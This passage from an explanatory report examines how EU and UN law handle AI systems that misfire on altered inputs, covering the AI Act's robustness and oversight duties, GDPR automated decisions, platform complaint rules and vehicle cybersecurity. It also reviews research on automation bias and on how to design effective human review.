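The freezes also harmed people whose accounts the banks had not frozen. Cash withdrawals rose unusually that September, and the central bank later attributed this to fear of the freezes, according to Thairath Online's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026). Many merchants also began to accept more cash. A bank that counts only the customers it wrongly blocks will miss this wider harm.

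EU negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025, and the European Parliament's economic committee approved them in May 2026 (MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026)). All payment companies will have to take part in out-of-court dispute resolution if the customer chooses it, according to the Parliament's *Payment services deal*, and customers will have access to human support, as Fintech News reports. EU data protection law already limits some decisions that software makes alone.

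The same rules may also lead companies to block more legitimate payments. They require companies to monitor transactions on both the paying and receiving sides and make them liable for failures, according to PwC Legal's *EU RegCORE Client Alert* (2026). The receiving company must freeze suspicious payments, and banks must refund customers who fall for certain impersonation scams. This is fair to the victims, who currently bear most of the losses from fraudulent transfers. But in Amazon's formula, a larger loss from a missed fraud lowers the probability of fraud at which the company should investigate. A bank that has to pay for more of the frauds it approves has the same reason to stop more payments.

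## What the law requires of robustness and human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, deals with altered inputs more directly than any other law. It will require some AI systems to resist inputs designed to make them fail, and to let people oversee and stop them. But neither duty applies before December 2027, and most driverless cars, content filters and payment fraud models fall outside both.

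### Resistance to altered inputs

Both duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These are safety components of certain regulated products, and systems used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing job applicants or scoring people's credit. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

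Article 15 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to give the system an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against several kinds of attack, including what the European Commission's *Article 15* calls "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That wording is almost exactly the definition that Gilmer and colleagues preferred, and it sets no distance limit.

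The Act sets no minimum robust accuracy either. Providers must state the level of robustness they tested, but they have a lot of freedom in choosing the test, and a lenient test could make a weak recogniser look robust.

Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, are supposed to fill in such details. A provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that this presumption gives providers a reason to adopt the standards. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

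The 2026 amendments also link Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products. A product that meets certain conditions under that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Ordinary software security is not enough, because the manufacturer's declaration must also cover what Article 15 requires.

### A person who can intervene

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

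These requirements generally do not oblige a person to review results before the system acts on them. A system could act on thousands of results an hour without anyone checking each one, as long as somebody could monitor it and intervene. Whether that is effective oversight depends on the risks, and the Act leaves much of that judgement to the companies.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities. The rule does not cover face checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so it would not have applied to a system like the one in Shanghai.

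The word "separately" matters a great deal. If each reviewer misses one false match in five, two reviewers who judge independently will together miss one in 25, but they will still miss one in five if the second just trusts the first.

### The later deadlines

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed both articles, partly because the standards were late, but did not change their text.

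| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can continue to sell that model unchanged. This spares companies from redesigning old products, but attackers have had the most time to study recognisers that haven't changed. A company might put off a more robust design because the change would bring the product under the Act.

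### What the Act leaves out

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, but point 5(b) excepts systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 apply this exception only when fraud detection is the system's main purpose. A bank's payment fraud model would therefore usually fall under the exception.

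The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that flags public benefit claims for possible fraud and passes them to a case handler, who decides. That system is high-risk because being flagged can delay or endanger a person's benefits. Oddly, the exception means that a bank's model that blocks a payment without any human review is not high-risk. The Act does cover models that assess whether borrowers will repay, and the loan model was by far the easiest to fool in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

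Content moderation is not among the Annex III uses, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists with their old and new deadlines. PhotoDNA might not count as AI under the Act, because it is a fixed formula.

Recognisers in cars can be safety components, but Articles 14 and 15 do not apply to them directly. EU vehicle approval law is in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and the Act mostly leaves the requirements for products in that section to the laws on each product. The European Parliament and Council expect those laws to include corresponding requirements "in due course", but the amendments set no date for cars. The amendments also moved machinery to Section B, and they require the Commission to have such rules in place for machinery by 2 August 2028.

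There is a case for these exclusions, because vehicle authorities know more about brakes and road tests than a general AI regulator does, and a second set of rules for every fraud model could slow a bank's response to new scams. But other laws then have to cover what the Act leaves out.

### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A human has to make such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the affected person's explicit consent. Article 22 therefore comes closest to a general requirement of human review before action.

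After an automated decision based on a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention and contest the result. When another law authorises the decision, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The GDPR's introduction mentions fraud prevention as a purpose for which lawmakers may authorise such decisions.

A frozen account would probably count as a significant effect under Article 22, but a single declined card payment probably would not. The article also doesn't help much with missed detections. It protects the person the decision is about, and when a bank approves a thief's payment, the victim needs a refund rather than a review of the score. The article does not mention altered inputs.

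In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a person a poor score, and a lender had refused that person a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the test is whether the score was decisive, even if an employee formally had the power to decide otherwise.

The judgment makes token review legally risky. Suppose an analyst at a bank confirms 998 of every 1,000 account freezes that a model recommends. That rate may reflect careful work if the model is excellent, but if the analyst rarely opens the file, a court could well find that the decisions were automated. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam similarly treated Uber's deactivation of drivers for suspected fraud as automated because staff involvement was little more than symbolic. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude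 that a company could comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

### Complaints to platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms remove posts without prior human review. The explanation they owe users under Article 17 must state whether software detected the content or made the decision. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain free of charge. Platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not by automated means alone. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules.

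This is a right to appeal after a platform has acted, and it seems worth having, given the share of decisions that platforms reverse. But "supervise" could mean either that a person reads each complaint or that one employee oversees software that answers thousands.

Neither article mentions altered inputs, but the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including how intentional manipulation of the service affects those risks. An assessment could reasonably cover images that people have edited to get past a filter. For AI built into these platforms, the 2026 amendments make these assessments, and the related safeguards and audits, the starting point for checking compliance with the AI Act.

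### Rules for cars

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, has applied to new types of car in the EU since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer must show that it identifies security risks, tests its protections, and monitors and responds to attacks on its vehicles. An authority certifies the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system for up to three years.

The regulation comes close to covering altered signs but does not mention them. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, though its example is a gearbox sensor. It defines cybersecurity as protection against threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components. Someone who alters a sign does not touch the car, so a manufacturer could argue that altered signs are a matter of road safety rather than cybersecurity. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception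 System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao criticises existing rules for concentrating on the vehicle and its parts and neglecting threats from outside.

The UN's rules on automated driving do not clearly settle this. Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, leaves protection against cyberattacks to Regulation 155. Regulation 157 requires the driver to take over when the car requests it. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Like remote assistance, this does not help when the system is confident in a misreading and so does not request help.

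In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in general. It relies on audits of the manufacturer, tests, monitoring of cars in use and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough. An inspector could ask for evidence about altered signs under this regulation, but much would depend on whether the inspector thought to.

The United States does not require equivalent approval before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA acts afterwards through investigations and recalls, as it did with Waymo and the school buses. NHTSA's 2022 cybersecurity guidance is voluntary, but it is more explicit than the UN regulation. It advises manufacturers to consider modified road signs and inputs that cause false positives in machine learning.

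| Rules | Review before action | Appeal after action | Mention of altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Only for remote biometric identification | No | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | For significant decisions, with broad exceptions | Often | No |
| DSA, Articles 17 and 20 | No | Yes | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | No | No | Sensor manipulation, but not signs |
| US federal vehicle rules | No | No | Only in voluntary guidance |

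### How well people catch machine errors

Laws that require a human overseer assume that this person will notice mistakes, but automation bias is a reason to doubt that. Psychologists knew of it from aviation long before modern AI and mostly regard it as a problem of attention. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, its causes include tiredness, workload, training and how a screen presents information.

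Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82% and 46%, but they still misclassified most of the X-rays that came with a wrong suggestion.

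In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues describe a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. All the doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, and the others scored 85%. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. But it clearly did not make the doctors immune to bad advice, which is a problem for a law that relies on awareness of that risk.

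Altered images, which seldom fool people, may be easier to check than diagnoses or altered payments.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because they make faulty systems seem safe and shift the blame from agencies and developers to the employee who was supposed to catch the error. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a critic named Walter similarly complains that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

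Green's argument is strongest when an agency uses oversight to justify buying a system it would otherwise reject. It is weaker against review as an extra safeguard, since a reviewer who catches only half the errors may still prevent a lot of harm.

Enforcement is also difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single wrong decision does not prove automation bias, because a careful person might have made the same mistake. They suggest that experts could examine working conditions, for instance by checking how quickly an overseer approved each case. They also see a mismatch in responsibility, because Article 14 places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, while the organisation using the system controls the workload and training. Another article requires that organisation to choose competent overseers and support them, but does not mention automation bias.

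### What effective review needs

Human review can work well when it is designed for the task. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, which involved about 106,000 women, software scored X-rays for risk in one group. One radiologist read most of that group's images and two read the riskiest, while two read every image in the comparison group. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 under the usual procedure, with 44% less reading work. A specialist still looked at every image, and the software mainly decided which ones needed a second reader. The trial did not involve anyone deliberately lowering the scores to avoid a second reading.

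More intervention is not always better. Let e be the share of the machine's results that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and b the share of correct results that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)b.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the machine is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors. If they also overturn 0.2% of its correct results, the error rate falls to about 0.6%. If they overturn 2%, it rises to about 2.4%, more than twice the rate without review. The extra errors may be acceptable if the machine's own errors are much more harmful, but an organisation cannot know without measuring how often reviewers catch errors and how often they overturn correct results.

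Reviewers also need to think before they see the system's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software slowed them down, for example by requiring them to make their own decision first. Participants liked these designs least, so a company that chooses review software based on staff preferences may reject the designs that reduce reliance on wrong advice.

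Correcting a mistake should not take much more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. A content reviewer who can agree with the filter in one click, but must fill in a long form to overrule it, is likewise tempted to agree.

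Rare errors are especially hard to catch. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported that volunteers searching for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports deal with this partly by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that their staff check. This keeps staff alert and shows how many weapons they miss.

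Platforms and banks could also plant known machine errors, including altered inputs, among the cases their reviewers check. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 72% and 88%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem. A robotaxi company could send its remote staff recorded scenes with known answers to learn how often they make a mistake like the one in Austin.

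Green would require an organisation to provide evidence that its oversight works before it starts using the system. Laux and Ruschemeier also see testing each oversight arrangement as a possible gold standard, but they doubt that European lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A checklist based on current research would be cheaper, but it could not measure how many errors the reviewers catch. A company that already has a review queue could measure this at very little cost by planting a hundred known errors in it.
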